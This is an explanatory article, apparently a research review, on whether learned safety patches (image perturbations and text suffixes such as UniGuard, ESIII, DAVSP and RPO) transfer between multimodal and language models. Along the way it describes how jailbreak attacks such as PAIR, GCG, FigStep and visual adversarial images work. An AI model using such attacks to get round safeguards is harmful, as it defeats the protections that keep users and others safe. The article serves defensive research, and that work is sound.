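# Why Input-Space Safety Perturbations Transfer Across Different Multimodal Models

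## What a safety patch is and what it means for one to transfer

A multimodal model is an AI system that takes more than one kind of input, most often images and text, and replies in text. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but the training does not work on every input. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to produce harmful output despite this training.

A safety patch is a defence that changes a model's inputs and leaves the model itself unchanged. It is a small learned change to an image, or a short learned string of text, that the service's operator adds to every input so that the model responds more safely. Researchers optimise the patch once, on a single source model. The patch transfers if it also protects a target model, meaning a different model on which nobody trained it. Several groups have reported patches that transfer.

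Transfer between models is slightly surprising. A learned image patch looks like noise to a person, and the optimisation fits it to the exact weights of one network. Another network has different weights, and often a different design and training data too.

### From pixels to an answer

LLaVA-1.5, an open model that appears throughout the safety-patch literature, takes an image and text together, such as a photograph of a kitchen shelf and the question "Which of these bottles is bleach?" In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built it from two existing networks and a small connector between them.

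The photograph enters the model at 336 × 336 pixels, each with three numbers between 0 and 255 for red, green and blue, or 338,688 numbers in all. The vision encoder, CLIP, is a network trained to match pictures with captions. It divides the picture into a 24 × 24 grid and turns each of the 576 squares into a list of 1,024 numerical features. The language model cannot use these lists directly, so a projector, here a two-layer network, converts each one into a list of 5,120 numbers, the form in which the language model receives a word. (The sizes come from *X-LLaVA* (2024) and apply to the larger version of the model.) The picture is now in effect 576 extra words. According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), these come before the user's question, and the language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, predicting each token from everything before it.

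Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tit-for-Tat*, compress all this into one line:

y = M([W·E(x), t])

Here x is the image, E the vision encoder, W the projector, t the text, M the language model and y the answer. The square brackets join the two inputs into one sequence.

People call this design adapter-style because the projector adapts one pretrained network to another. LLaVA's training first updates only the projector, using image-caption pairs, and then updates the projector and the language model together, using example conversations about images. The vision encoder stays frozen throughout, so the CLIP inside LLaVA-1.5 is the same CLIP that anyone can download.

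An early-fusion model has no separate vision encoder. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a single network that handles raw squares of pixels and text together from the first layer, with almost nothing specific to images except one linear step that turns each square into a vector. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) found that the network's shallow layers learn to act as a kind of vision encoder.

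(The terminology is a mess. Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, use "early fusion" for models that train on images from the start, and theirs keep a ready-made encoder. In what follows the term always means that there is no separate encoder.)

Adapter-style models and their close relatives are still the norm. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu et al., 2026) calls encoder-based designs the dominant paradigm for image understanding and includes Llama 4, Kimi K2.5 and Gemma 4 among them. That may change, because Chen and colleagues extrapolate from their scaling curves that encoder-free models catch up with encoder-based ones at roughly a thousandth of the training compute of a recent flagship model.

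### Three kinds of patch

Write x for the user's image, δ for the learned pixels and T(x) for the picture that the model actually receives. An additive patch is the simplest case:

T(x) = x + δ

The software adds the same δ to every image, pixel by pixel, and clips any sum that falls outside the valid range. *UniGuard* (Oh, Jin and colleagues, 2024) and ESIII, a method from Hao and colleagues, both use additive patches.

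A border patch leaves the user's pixels alone and puts the learned ones around them:

T(x) = Resize(x) + m⊙δ

The software shrinks the image, centres it on a blank canvas of the original size and fills the surrounding frame with the patch. The mask m is 1 in the frame and 0 inside it, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, so δ never touches the picture. *DAVSP* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) adopted this form for safety because additive patches disturb edges, textures and colours. Designers therefore keep additive patches faint, which limits their effect. A border doesn't need to be faint, and it can cover much of the input. *Exploring the Transferability of Visual Prompting for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), whose patches serve ordinary tasks and not safety, uses a canvas 224 pixels wide with a frame 30 pixels deep on each side. That leaves 164 × 164 pixels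 for the user's photograph, so the patch covers 46% of what the model receives. Shrinking the photograph lowers its resolution. *DAVSP* describes this loss as typically negligible, though small print presumably suffers first.

A text patch is a string τ that the operator adds to the user's text t, either in front, giving [τ; t], or at the end, as in UniGuard. A human-written safety sentence, such as "DO NOT include harmful content in your response", serves the same purpose without any learning. It is not a patch by the definition used here, but it is important for interpreting the evidence because UniGuard, ESIII and DAVSP all combine their image patch with some form of safety text.

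### Learning an image patch

Training a patch requires a number that says how badly the source model is currently behaving. A common choice is

L(δ) = −Σ log p(s | T(x), t)

where p is the source model's probability of producing a response s, and the sum runs over a set of responses that the researchers want. The loss L is low when the model finds those responses likely. Hao and colleagues use safety sentences for s ("Safety takes the highest priority" is one) and train the patch so that the model, when asked to describe the image, produces them. Oh and colleagues work from the opposite end. They take 574 harmful strings and push their probability down. The DAVSP authors add a second term, which acts on the source model's internal state and not only on its output.

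Every step from pixel to answer probability is differentiable, so calculus gives the effect on L of nudging any one pixel. Ordinary training computes this for the network's weights and then adjusts the weights. Patch training freezes the weights and adjusts the pixels:

δ ← clip(δ − η·∇L(δ), −ε, ε)

The gradient ∇L(δ) lists, for each colour value in the patch, how fast the loss rises as that value rises. The algorithm takes a small step of size η the other way. Then the clip pulls any entry that has strayed beyond the size limit ε back to the limit. Researchers repeat this for hundreds or thousands of steps, over many different inputs, so that δ cannot specialise in one of them. The procedure goes by the name projected gradient descent, the clip being the projection. (Many implementations use only the sign of each gradient entry, so that every value moves by the same fixed amount.)

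Papers usually write ε as a fraction of the colour range. With ε = 32/255, each of a pixel's three colour values may change by at most 32 levels out of 255, about an eighth of the range. An orange pixel with red 200, green 120 and blue 30 can end up with red anywhere from 168 to 232, green from 88 to 152, and blue from 0 to 62, since values can't go below 0. This is an L∞ limit, which caps only the largest change to any value, so all 112,896 pixels of a 336 × 336 image can change this much at once. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) points out that such a limit leads to small changes in many places, whereas a limit on the number of altered values leads to changes in only a few.

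A limit of 32 levels is not especially strict. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) used a limit of 10 so that people would barely notice the change. Oh and colleagues tried 16, 32 and 64. Larger limits generally stopped more attacks, but 64 could hurt accuracy on harmless questions, so they judged 32 a reasonable balance. A border patch has no ε, so each value in the frame can be anything from 0 to 255.

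### Why text needs a search

None of this carries over directly to words. Changing a colour value from 120 to 121 barely alters a picture, but there is no equally small change to the token "bleach" that gives another token. The language model turns each token into a list of numbers, and one can compute a gradient for that list, but a step along the gradient nearly always gives numbers that match no token, so an operator who can only send text cannot send them.

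So the optimiser has to search. Oh and colleagues start from random tokens, 16 of them in their preferred setting. For each position, they use the gradient to estimate which 100 vocabulary entries would lower the loss most. They then run the model with each candidate in turn and keep the one that lowers the loss most. These trials are necessary because the gradient is only a local approximation and swapping a token is a big jump. One pass over the string can take 1,600 trials, and they make many passes. The resulting string is often ungrammatical.

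### Attack success and utility

The usual score for a defence is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a judge marks the model's reply as harmful. If a model receives 200 harmful requests and the judge marks 50 of the replies as harmful, the rate is 25%.

Nearly all the difficulty in measuring an attack's success rate lies in judging the model's replies. Hao and colleagues use a model trained on human feedback about harmful content. Oh and colleagues use the Perspective API, a service that rates text for abusiveness, and count an attack as successful if any of five scores (for toxicity, threats, profanity and so on) exceeds 0.5. Dangerous instructions written politely would probably not be counted. DAVSP instead reports the share of malicious queries that the model resists, as judged by another language model, because matching refusal phrases misclassifies replies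 that open with "I'm sorry" and then go on to help. So a rate of 25% need not mean the same thing in two papers, and comparisons are mostly safe only within a paper.

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless, so researchers also measure utility, which is how well the model does on ordinary harmless tasks with the patch applied. Some use standard tests of visual question answering, such as MM-Vet and A-OKVQA. Hao and colleagues also measure the share of harmless requests that get an acceptable answer. In one of their comparisons, on the model Qwen-VL-Chat, an earlier defence that adds safety prompts to the text cut attack success from 91.85% to 3.98%, but it also cut that share from 97.14% to 36.73%.

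### Universality is not transfer

A patch is universal if it works for many inputs on one model, and it transfers if it keeps its effect on another model. The two properties are easy to confuse, partly because "universal" sounds like it covers both.

A patch can be universal, meaning that it works across many inputs, without transferring to other models. Suppose a team trains a patch on model A and tests it on 100 harmful inputs that were not used in training. The patch cuts the number of harmful outputs from 80 to 10, so it is universal on A. When the team tests the same patched inputs on model B, the number falls only from 70 to 68. The patch is still universal on A, but it has not transferred in any useful sense. A change can also transfer without being universal, for example if it is tuned for a single photograph and works on models A, B and C, but only for that photograph.

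Transfer is a matter of degree and is usually partial. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues studied image classifiers, networks that assign a label to a picture, and looked for one small perturbation per network that would change its labels on most pictures. The perturbation they computed on ResNet-152 changed that network's labels on 84.0% of new images. On five other networks, the same perturbation changed between 45.5% and 50.5% of labels. They called such perturbations "doubly universal" because they work across both images and networks.

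In terms of the training loss, a patch that lowers L on the source model transfers if it also lowers the corresponding loss on the target model without further training. Zhang and colleagues set up their work on visual prompting this way.

### Why a defender would want transfer

Training a patch directly on a model requires gradients, and computing them requires the model's weights. The model's developer has the weights, but a company that builds a homework helper on someone else's commercial model reaches it only through an API. The company can make an input-space change by editing the picture and the words before sending them, but it cannot make a representation-space change, which would alter the model's internal numerical state. It also cannot compute how the loss depends on a pixel. For this case, DAVSP proposes training the patch on an open model and applying it unchanged to the closed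 one, which helps only if the patch transfers.

The hope that safety patches might transfer between models came from research on attacks. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that small perturbations crafted to fool one image classifier often fooled others with a different number of layers, and even others trained on separate data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called this the most intriguing fact about such perturbations. The 2024 work on visual prompting cites the transfer of attacks as its inspiration for transferring helpful images between multimodal models. UniGuard and ESIII use projected gradient descent, the standard optimiser for attacks, but with a safety objective.

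## How well safety patches transfer in published tests

Three groups each trained an image patch on one multimodal model and report that it transfers to others. Their methods are UniGuard, ESIII and DAVSP. A fourth group trained a text string on the language model Llama-2 and applied it to several other language models, including GPT-4.

Harmful output falls on the target models, often by a lot, but it is hard to tell how much of the fall comes from the learned patch. An attack built for the source model may barely work on the target, leaving little for the patch to prevent. The three image defences also come with safety text. A sentence such as "DO NOT include harmful content in your response" works on any model that can follow English instructions, so it could protect the target even if the learned pixels did nothing.

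### When the attack itself may not transfer

Oh and colleagues trained UniGuard's image patch on LLaVA-1.5, using a single attack image, to make the model less likely to generate their 574 harmful strings. For the text, they tested both a learned suffix and the handwritten sentence quoted above.

The attack images come from a method that Qi, Huang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*. It tunes an image until the model becomes more willing to write hateful text. The strong version allows any pixel values, and a milder version stays within a fixed distance of an ordinary photograph. Oh and colleagues paired these images with RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that tend to draw offensive continuations, and scored the replies with the Perspective API. The attack success rates, in percent, were:

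| Model | Attack image | No defence | Image patch + learned text | Image patch + handwritten sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (source) | strong | 81.61 | 25.17 | 25.69 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (source) | mild | 73.73 | 19.95 | 21.52 |
| MiniGPT-4 | strong | 37.20 | 24.98 | 25.88 |
| MiniGPT-4 | mild | 41.77 | 25.94 | 21.02 |
| InstructBLIP | strong | 59.80 | 59.35 | 43.79 |
| InstructBLIP | mild | 58.47 | 52.34 | 41.03 |

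UniGuard prevents about 70% of otherwise successful attacks on LLaVA-1.5. It prevents 30% to 50% on MiniGPT-4 and 1% to 30% on InstructBLIP, depending on the attack and the text.

The strong attack on InstructBLIP is the most informative case. Adding the image patch and the learned suffix barely changes the attack's success rate, from 59.80% to 59.35%. The same image patch with the handwritten sentence lowers it to 43.79%. The learned pixels therefore can't have done much by themselves on InstructBLIP, unless the learned suffix cancelled their benefit.

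The learned text doesn't transfer very well either. It beats the handwritten sentence in both tests on the source model, LLaVA-1.5. The gap was also wide when Oh and colleagues used text alone against the strong attack on that model, with 56.21% for the learned suffix and 67.36% for the handwritten sentence. Most of that advantage disappears on the target models, where the learned text does worse than the handwritten sentence in three of the four tests.

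(The image patch alone brought the rate on LLaVA-1.5 down to 38.78%, so the pixels mattered more than the text there. Oh and colleagues ran this kind of breakdown only on LLaVA-1.5.)

The MiniGPT-4 result has a different problem, which is that the attack images may have had little effect on the model even without a defense. Oh and colleagues don't state which model they made the images for, but LLaVA-1.5 is the obvious guess because its undefended rate was 81.61%. Qi and colleagues found that 34.8% of MiniGPT-4's replies counted as toxic with an ordinary picture and no attack. Attack images made for MiniGPT-4 itself raised this to 67.2%, images made for InstructBLIP raised it to 52.4%, and images made for an earlier LLaVA raised it to 44.8%. In the UniGuard test, MiniGPT-4's undefended rate was 37.20%, much closer to the rate with no attack than to any of the rates under attack. The comparison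 is rough, since Qi and colleagues count six kinds of toxicity and Oh and colleagues count five, but other results support the same conclusion.

The toxic replies on MiniGPT-4 may have come mainly from the text prompts, which are provocative enough without an image. That would explain why the strong attack did less harm on MiniGPT-4 than the mild one. It would also explain why blurring the strong attack images halved the success rate on LLaVA-1.5 but didn't help on MiniGPT-4 (38.92%), and why blurring the mild ones lowered MiniGPT-4's rate only from 41.77% to 36.35%. SmoothLLM, a defence that scrambles several copies of the text but doesn't change the image, fits the same explanation. It had almost no effect on LLaVA-1.5 (77.86%) but was the best of the rival defences on MiniGPT-4 (28.78%).

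The fall from 37.20% to 24.98% on MiniGPT-4 is probably real, but it is weak evidence that the patch protects the model from visual jailbreaks. UniGuard more likely made the model somewhat less offensive when completing offensive sentences, which a plain instruction can also do.

The results for InstructBLIP are harder to interpret. Its undefended rate of nearly 60% is well above the 34.2% that Qi and colleagues measured on it without an attack, so the images may have had some effect. But blurring the strong attack images raised the rate further, to 69.31%, which is unexpected if their fine detail caused the harm.

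Oh and colleagues also tested UniGuard on two proprietary models, GPT-4V and Gemini Pro. GPT-4V's content filter blocked about 30% of the adversarial prompts, and only 10% of the rest succeeded, so around 7% of all the attacks worked without UniGuard. They report some further improvement with it. On Gemini Pro, they switched off the safety filter and found that the attack worked. They describe the improvement from the image patch with the handwritten sentence as "remarkable". They show both models' results in a bar chart but give no exact rates for the defended models. They did not test the rival defences on either model, citing limited resources and the models' proprietary nature.

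### An image that makes the model recite safety instructions

The tests of ESIII and DAVSP mostly avoid the problem of attacks made for another model. Their main attacks use fixed sets of images that show a harmful request as a picture or as typeset words. Nobody tuned these images to a particular model's weights, and they work on every model in the two studies.

Hao and colleagues train ESIII's image, which starts blank, on ten safety instructions, including "Check carefully whether the image is harmful" and "Respond with 'Sorry' when malicious intent is detected." When a user sends a request, the software adds the trained image to the user's image and puts two randomly chosen instructions from the ten before the text.

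The choice of instructions strongly affects the result. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, the attack success rate was 5.22% with the full set and 35.26% when Hao and colleagues left out the instructions on how to respond to a malicious request. Wordier versions of the same instructions gave 32.59%. They attribute this to the training method, because the loss covers the full text of each sentence and long sentences are harder to embed in an image.

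Their main test uses MM-SafetyBench, in which the harmful content is mostly in the image and the accompanying text is fairly innocent. It has 1,680 harmful requests, and the judge model is Beaver-dam-7B. On LLaVA-1.5-13B they measured the text and the image separately:

- with no defence, 78.30% of attacks succeeded;
- with the safety sentences alone, 67.34%;
- with the learned image alone, 10.46%;
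- with both, 5.22%.

This is the best published evidence that a learned image can provide most of the protection on a source model. The result also holds beyond LLaVA. On MiniGPT4-v2, the text alone gave 66.09% and the image alone 4.65%, and on Qwen-VL-Chat the figures were 83.26% and 12.84%.

These sentences were weak, so their results don't show that text matters little. In the same study, AdaShield, a defence that uses only text prompts, brought LLaVA-1.5-13B down to 12.84%, nearly as low as the learned image, though it also made the model reject many harmless requests. The apparent benefit of a patch therefore depends on the text it is compared with.

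To test transfer, Hao and colleagues trained the image on each of the three models and used it to defend the other two. They call the transfer robust and attribute it to the universality of the security instructions. They published the cross-model results as two heat maps, without an accompanying table. One shows attack success, and the other shows the share of harmless requests that still got an acceptable answer.

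As described, the test applied ESIII as a whole, including its safety sentences. That would normally make the result hard to interpret, but the sentences alone had removed only about a tenth of successful attacks, so a very low attack success rate on a target model would be hard to explain without the image. ESIII is therefore potentially the strongest case for pixel changes that transfer, but its key results are unfortunately shown as colours on a grid. Results for each target model with the sentences alone would have made the case much more convincing.

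### The text-only control

DAVSP is the only one of the three with such a row. Zhang and colleagues trained its border patch on LLaVA-1.5-13B, using a signal from inside the model as well as the model's replies. They collected 470 harmful requests that the model reliably refuses and 470 harmless ones, and recorded the model's internal state at a middle layer after the last word of each input. Subtracting the average state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, and scaling the result to length 1, gives a direction v, which they call the harmfulness vector. For an input x with internal state h(x), the score

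s(x) = v · h(x)

is then high when the model is treating the request as harmful, or so the method assumes. (Zhang and colleagues checked this on the source model. When they pushed the score up by editing the internal state directly, resistance to one set of attacks rose from 43.00% to 70.40%. Pushing it down lowered resistance to 38.60%.)

The patch is trained to widen the gap between the two groups. Each input adds to the loss as follows:

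- harmful request: max(0, μ₊ − s(x))
- harmless request: max(0, s(x) − μ₋)

The thresholds μ₊ and μ₋ are the average scores of the original harmful and harmless requests. Once a harmful request scores above μ₊, it adds nothing more to the loss. An earlier version without this limit badly damaged the model's ordinary answers. A smaller term, with weight 0.1, rewards the right reply.

None of this training involves the target models. The vector v belongs to LLaVA-1.5-13B and has no meaning inside Qwen2-VL. The patch can help Qwen2-VL only if the same pixels happen to push that model's internal state in a similarly useful direction.

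The text used with the patch is a manually written prompt from AdaShield. Zhang and colleagues tested each model with no defence, with this text alone, and with the text and the patch together. They used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to judge the replies. The percentages below are resistance rates. MM-SafetyBench here means the version that combines a generated picture with typeset words, and FigStep is a set of 500 images that show the harmful request as an unfinished typed list.

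| Model | Test | No defence | Text alone | Text + patch | Added by patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B (source) | MM-SafetyBench | 65.54 | 81.96 | 98.72 | +16.76 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B (source) | FigStep | 43.00 | 44.20 | 84.20 | +40.00 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | MM-SafetyBench | 58.45 | 98.72 | 99.59 | +0.87 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | FigStep | 44.80 | 99.40 | 100.00 | +0.60 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | MM-SafetyBench | 62.77 | 96.42 | 96.89 | +0.47 |
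| Qwen2-VL-7B | FigStep | 73.60 | 96.80 | 98.00 | +1.20 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | MM-SafetyBench | 60.98 | 89.73 | 90.07 | +0.34 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | FigStep | 58.00 | 67.40 | 70.40 | +3.00 |

Qwen2-VL's resistance on MM-SafetyBench rose from 62.77% with no defence to 96.89% with the text and a patch trained on LLaVA, an unrelated model. The text alone accounts for 33.65 of those 34.12 points, which a reader without the middle column could wrongly credit to the patch. Judging by the percentages, the test set had 1,480 questions, and Qwen2-VL failed on 551 of them with no defence, 53 with the text, and 46 with the text and the patch, so adding the patch reduced failures by seven.

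The text alone left almost no room for improvement on Qwen2-VL, and even less on LLaVA-1.5-7B, where it stopped 99.40% of FigStep attacks. That doesn't explain the patch's small gain on DeepSeek-VL, where the text alone let through nearly a third of FigStep attacks. The patch raised the share stopped by 3 percentage points there, compared with 40 on its source model, LLaVA-1.5-13B. It prevented 72% of the FigStep attacks that got past the text on LLaVA-1.5-13B and 9% of those that got past it on DeepSeek-VL.

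A second comparison accounts for the ceiling on Qwen2-VL. Zhang and colleagues also trained a DAVSP patch directly on that model, and it reached 99.12% on MM-SafetyBench, so a gain of at least 2.70 points over the text alone was possible. The patch trained on LLaVA gained 0.47 points, about a sixth of that. On FigStep, it gained 1.20 of a possible 2.40 points, or half.

These small gains may still be real. In twelve comparisons on target models, including those on two further versions of MM-SafetyBench, the patch helped in ten, made no difference in one, and did slight harm in one (DeepSeek-VL on images with typeset words only, from 95.07% to 94.53%). So many gains would be unlikely if the patch had no effect, although results on the same model are not independent. The average gain is 0.56 points. Chance could easily produce most of the individual differences, including the 3-point gain on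 DeepSeek-VL, which is 15 images out of 500.

The clearest gain is on LLaVA-1.5-7B, where failures on MM-SafetyBench fell from 19 to 6. This is a smaller version of the source model, so it is where one would most expect a patch to transfer. Zhang and colleagues tested usefulness on harmless questions for the source model and for the patch trained on Qwen2-VL, but their transfer results cover only resistance to attacks. Without that test, a model that stops 100% of attacks may also be refusing many harmless questions.

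The control measures only what the patch adds when the text is already present. If the patch and the text prevent largely the same attacks, the patch might work well on a target model by itself and still add little to the text. Testing the patch alone on Qwen2-VL would show whether it does, but none of the three studies reports a figure for an image patch alone on a target model. The distinction matters less in practice, because an operator who can add a patch can always add a sentence too, and the sentence needs no training.

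In a case study, Zhang and colleagues also mention that GPT-4o resisted malicious queries when given the patch from LLaVA-1.5-13B. This adds very little evidence of transfer because they give no success rate, and a handwritten prompt also has a large effect on other models.

### A learned suffix moved from Llama-2 to GPT-4

Text patches seem to transfer better. Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, trained a 20-token suffix on Llama-2-7B and applied it unchanged to other models. All of these are language models without image input, so the results are only indirect evidence about multimodal models.

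Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO) differs from UniGuard's text training in that it includes an attacker. Write p for the suffix and x̃ for a jailbroken version of a harmful request. Training looks for the p that minimises

L_safe(x̃*, p), where x̃* is the x̃ that minimises L_adv(x̃, p).

L_safe is low when the model is likely to refuse, and L_adv is low when it is likely to comply. Every 50 steps, the algorithm picks the available jailbreak that is most effective against the current suffix, and in between it searches for suffix tokens that defend better against that jailbreak. It runs for 500 steps in total and trains on 25 harmful requests. It chooses among three attacks. PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the request until the target complies, GCG searches for a string of tokens to attach to the request, and the third attack is a set of jailbreak prompts that people wrote by hand.

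The headline result for RPO is that it reduced PAIR's success rate on GPT-4 from 50% to 6% on JailbreakBench, a test with 100 harmful requests. GCG succeeded only 1% of the time on undefended GPT-4 and the handwritten prompts never did, so their 0% success rates with RPO are not evidence that RPO works. On GPT-3.5, RPO reduced PAIR's success rate from 76% to 6% and GCG's from 34% to 0%, while the handwritten prompts again never worked even without a defence. The GCG result is less impressive than it looks, because every other defence in the comparison also reduced GCG's success rate to 4% or less.

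That leaves PAIR as the main evidence for transfer to the two proprietary models, and PAIR also appears in the second test that Zhou and colleagues ran, HarmBench, which has 400 harmful requests. The table gives its success rate in percent:

| Model | JailbreakBench, no defence | JailbreakBench, with RPO | HarmBench, no defence | HarmBench, with RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B (source) | 4 | 0 | 9.4 | 5.0 |
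| Vicuna-13B | 82 | 16 | 50.3 | 32.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76 | 6 | 36.3 | 29.4 |
| GPT-4 | 50 | 6 | 33.8 | 31.2 |

On GPT-4, the same suffix lowers the success rate of the same kind of attack by 44 points in one test but by only 2.6 on HarmBench. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker HarmBench results to its unfamiliar attacks and its broader range of requests, such as requests for copyrighted text. Unfamiliar attacks can't explain this gap, because the attack was PAIR, one of the three used in training. The range of requests could explain it, and so could the judges, which also differ between the two benchmarks. Whatever the cause, the 6% attack success rate on GPT-4 depends heavily on the benchmark.

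RPO lowers the average success rate of six attacks on HarmBench from 48.0% to 29.6% on Vicuna, from 27.2% to 18.5% on GPT-3.5, and from 19.2% to 15.7% on GPT-4. On both GPT models, nearly two thirds of the improvement comes from one attack, GCG.

It is also uncertain how much the learned tokens contribute, because there is no control with a handwritten safety sentence in place of the suffix. The closest comparison is a rival defence that adds a few examples to the prompt without any optimisation. Against PAIR on JailbreakBench, it reduced the attack success rate to 10% on GPT-4 and 8% on GPT-3.5, compared with 6% on each for RPO. With 100 requests, RPO's lead is four requests on GPT-4 and two on GPT-3.5. RPO had a clearer lead on Vicuna (16% against 27%) and Qwen (4% against 16%), so the optimisation probably found something that transfers.

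RPO failed most obviously on Vicuna, where the handwritten jailbreaks succeeded 79% of the time without a defence and 70% with RPO. Rephrasing the user's request reduced the rate to 15%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the suffix helped little because Vicuna had too little safety training. They think RPO strengthens a model's existing tendency to refuse rather than creating a new one.

These tests mostly use attacks that are not optimised against the suffix. When Zhou and colleagues let the attacker optimise against it, PAIR's success rate rose only from 16% to 20% on Vicuna and stayed at 0% on Llama-2. They did not run this harder test on the GPT models, so it covers only one case of transfer.

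### Newer models

All of the target models tested so far are old by the standards of late 2026. No 2026 study appears to have applied a safety patch learned on one model, unchanged, to a current model and compared the result with safety text alone.

A few tests cover related defences. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (2026) tests UniGuard as a baseline on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma-3, and finds that it performs poorly against cross-modal attacks, which exploit the combination of image and text. The paper compares UniGuard with other kinds of defence, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the transferred pixels.

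*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) tests AdaShield's text defence on Qwen3-VL-8B. Attack success with harmful images fell from 57.65% to 36.38%, so the text prevented a little over a third of the successful attacks. In the DAVSP study, an AdaShield prompt prevented about 90% of them on Qwen2-VL. The two studies used different attacks, so this doesn't show that newer models respond less to safety text. Qwen3-VL under these attacks would be a good place to test a transferred patch, because many of the attacks still succeed despite the text defence.

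Much of the software for such a test already exists. Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) built *OmniSafeBench-MM*, a toolbox with 13 attacks and 15 defences, including UniGuard and the handwritten AdaShield prompt, and used it to test 18 models, including Qwen3-VL and GPT-5. Someone could train a single patch on LLaVA-1.5 and run it on the other models with the text, without the text, and with untrained pixels in place of the trained ones.

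## The view that models share fragile but useful features

Even a gain of a few points on a target model needs explaining, because the optimiser that produced the patch never used that model's weights. The best-known explanation comes from research on image classifiers. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that ordinary photographs contain patterns that predict the right label, but that a tiny change to the pixels can reverse these patterns. People mostly can't see them, but classifiers learn them because ordinary training rewards only accuracy. Two classifiers trained on similar data probably learn many of the same patterns, so a perturbation that reverses them in one should also affect the other.

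If this view holds for safety patches, a patch fitted to LLaVA-1.5 would transfer to Qwen2-VL because its pixels affect fragile patterns that both models use. This is an extrapolation, since the original experiments involved neither refusals nor language models.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for a two-class problem, where each image x has a label y of +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. For example, a feature could measure how furry the image looks.

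A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over the data. In other words, f tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other.

It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if it stays useful after an adversary makes the worst allowed change to every image:

E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, with the minimum over all δ in Δ(x).

Here Δ(x) is the set of allowed changes, for example all those that shift each colour value by at most 8 levels. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, with ρ clearly above 0, but fails the second even for γ = 0. Suppose y · f(x) averages 0.3 and an allowed change can lower it by 0.5 on every image. The average then falls to −0.2, so the feature now points to the wrong class on average.

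The adversary in this definition can choose a different δ for each image, but a safety patch has to use the same δ for every image. A feature can therefore be non-robust even if no single patch would reverse it on most images.

### Learning from mislabelled pictures

To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and a standard classifier. For each photograph they picked a new class, perturbed the pixels slightly until the classifier chose that class, and changed the label to match. A picture of a dog might now have the label "cat" and still look like a dog to anyone. They trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels. They did the same with a restricted version of ImageNet, a larger collection. The new classifiers' accuracy, in percent, was:

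| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, correct labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed, new labels chosen at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed, new labels chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most convincing, even though its numbers are the lowest. If the rule labels every dog "cat", then the visible shape of a dog predicts "cat" throughout the training set, and a classifier that relied on that shape would misclassify nearly every new dog. The perturbations must therefore contain information about what cats look like to a classifier.

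The random-label result is weaker than it looks. A small perturbation can't reverse a robust feature, but it can strengthen one slightly, and a classifier could learn from that. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear model on robust features alone. It reached 23.5% on CIFAR-10 after training on the random-label images but only 6.81%, worse than guessing, after training on the fixed-rule images. (Goh sets the 23.5% against a total of 88%, which looks like the ImageNet figure. Against 63.3% the leak is a larger share.)

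Another commenter, Eric Wallace, suggested that the second classifier was in effect copying the first. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the result holds when the two have different architectures, so the second can't be copying weights. It may be copying features, but that is their own hypothesis. The copied features do work on normal photographs, which supports their reading.

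Ilyas and colleagues also tested the link to transfer by training five architectures on fixed-rule images made with a ResNet-50, a common image classifier. The better an architecture did on normal photographs after this training, the more often attacks made on the ResNet-50 also fooled a normally trained classifier of that architecture. This is expected if shared fragile features cause transfer. But the trend is based on five architectures, and a general resemblance to ResNet-50 could raise both accuracy on normal photographs and the rate of transfer.

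### Two models that agree on 60% of their features

A linear example shows how much transfer to expect. Models A and B each compute a score by adding up 10,000 weak features, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. A patch can move each feature by up to 8/255, or about 0.031. The best patch for A moves every feature in the direction of A's weight, which shifts A's score by

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.031 ≈ 3.1.

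No single feature contributes more than about 0.0003, but they all push the same way.

Now suppose B's weights have the same sign as A's on 60% of the features. The same patch pushes B's score the right way on 6,000 features and the wrong way on 4,000, for a net shift of

(6,000 − 4,000) × 0.01 × 0.031 ≈ 0.63.

The shift on B is a fifth of the shift on A. In general, the shift on B is 2a − 1 times the shift on A, where a is the share of signs that agree, so 90% agreement would preserve four fifths of the effect and 50% would preserve none.

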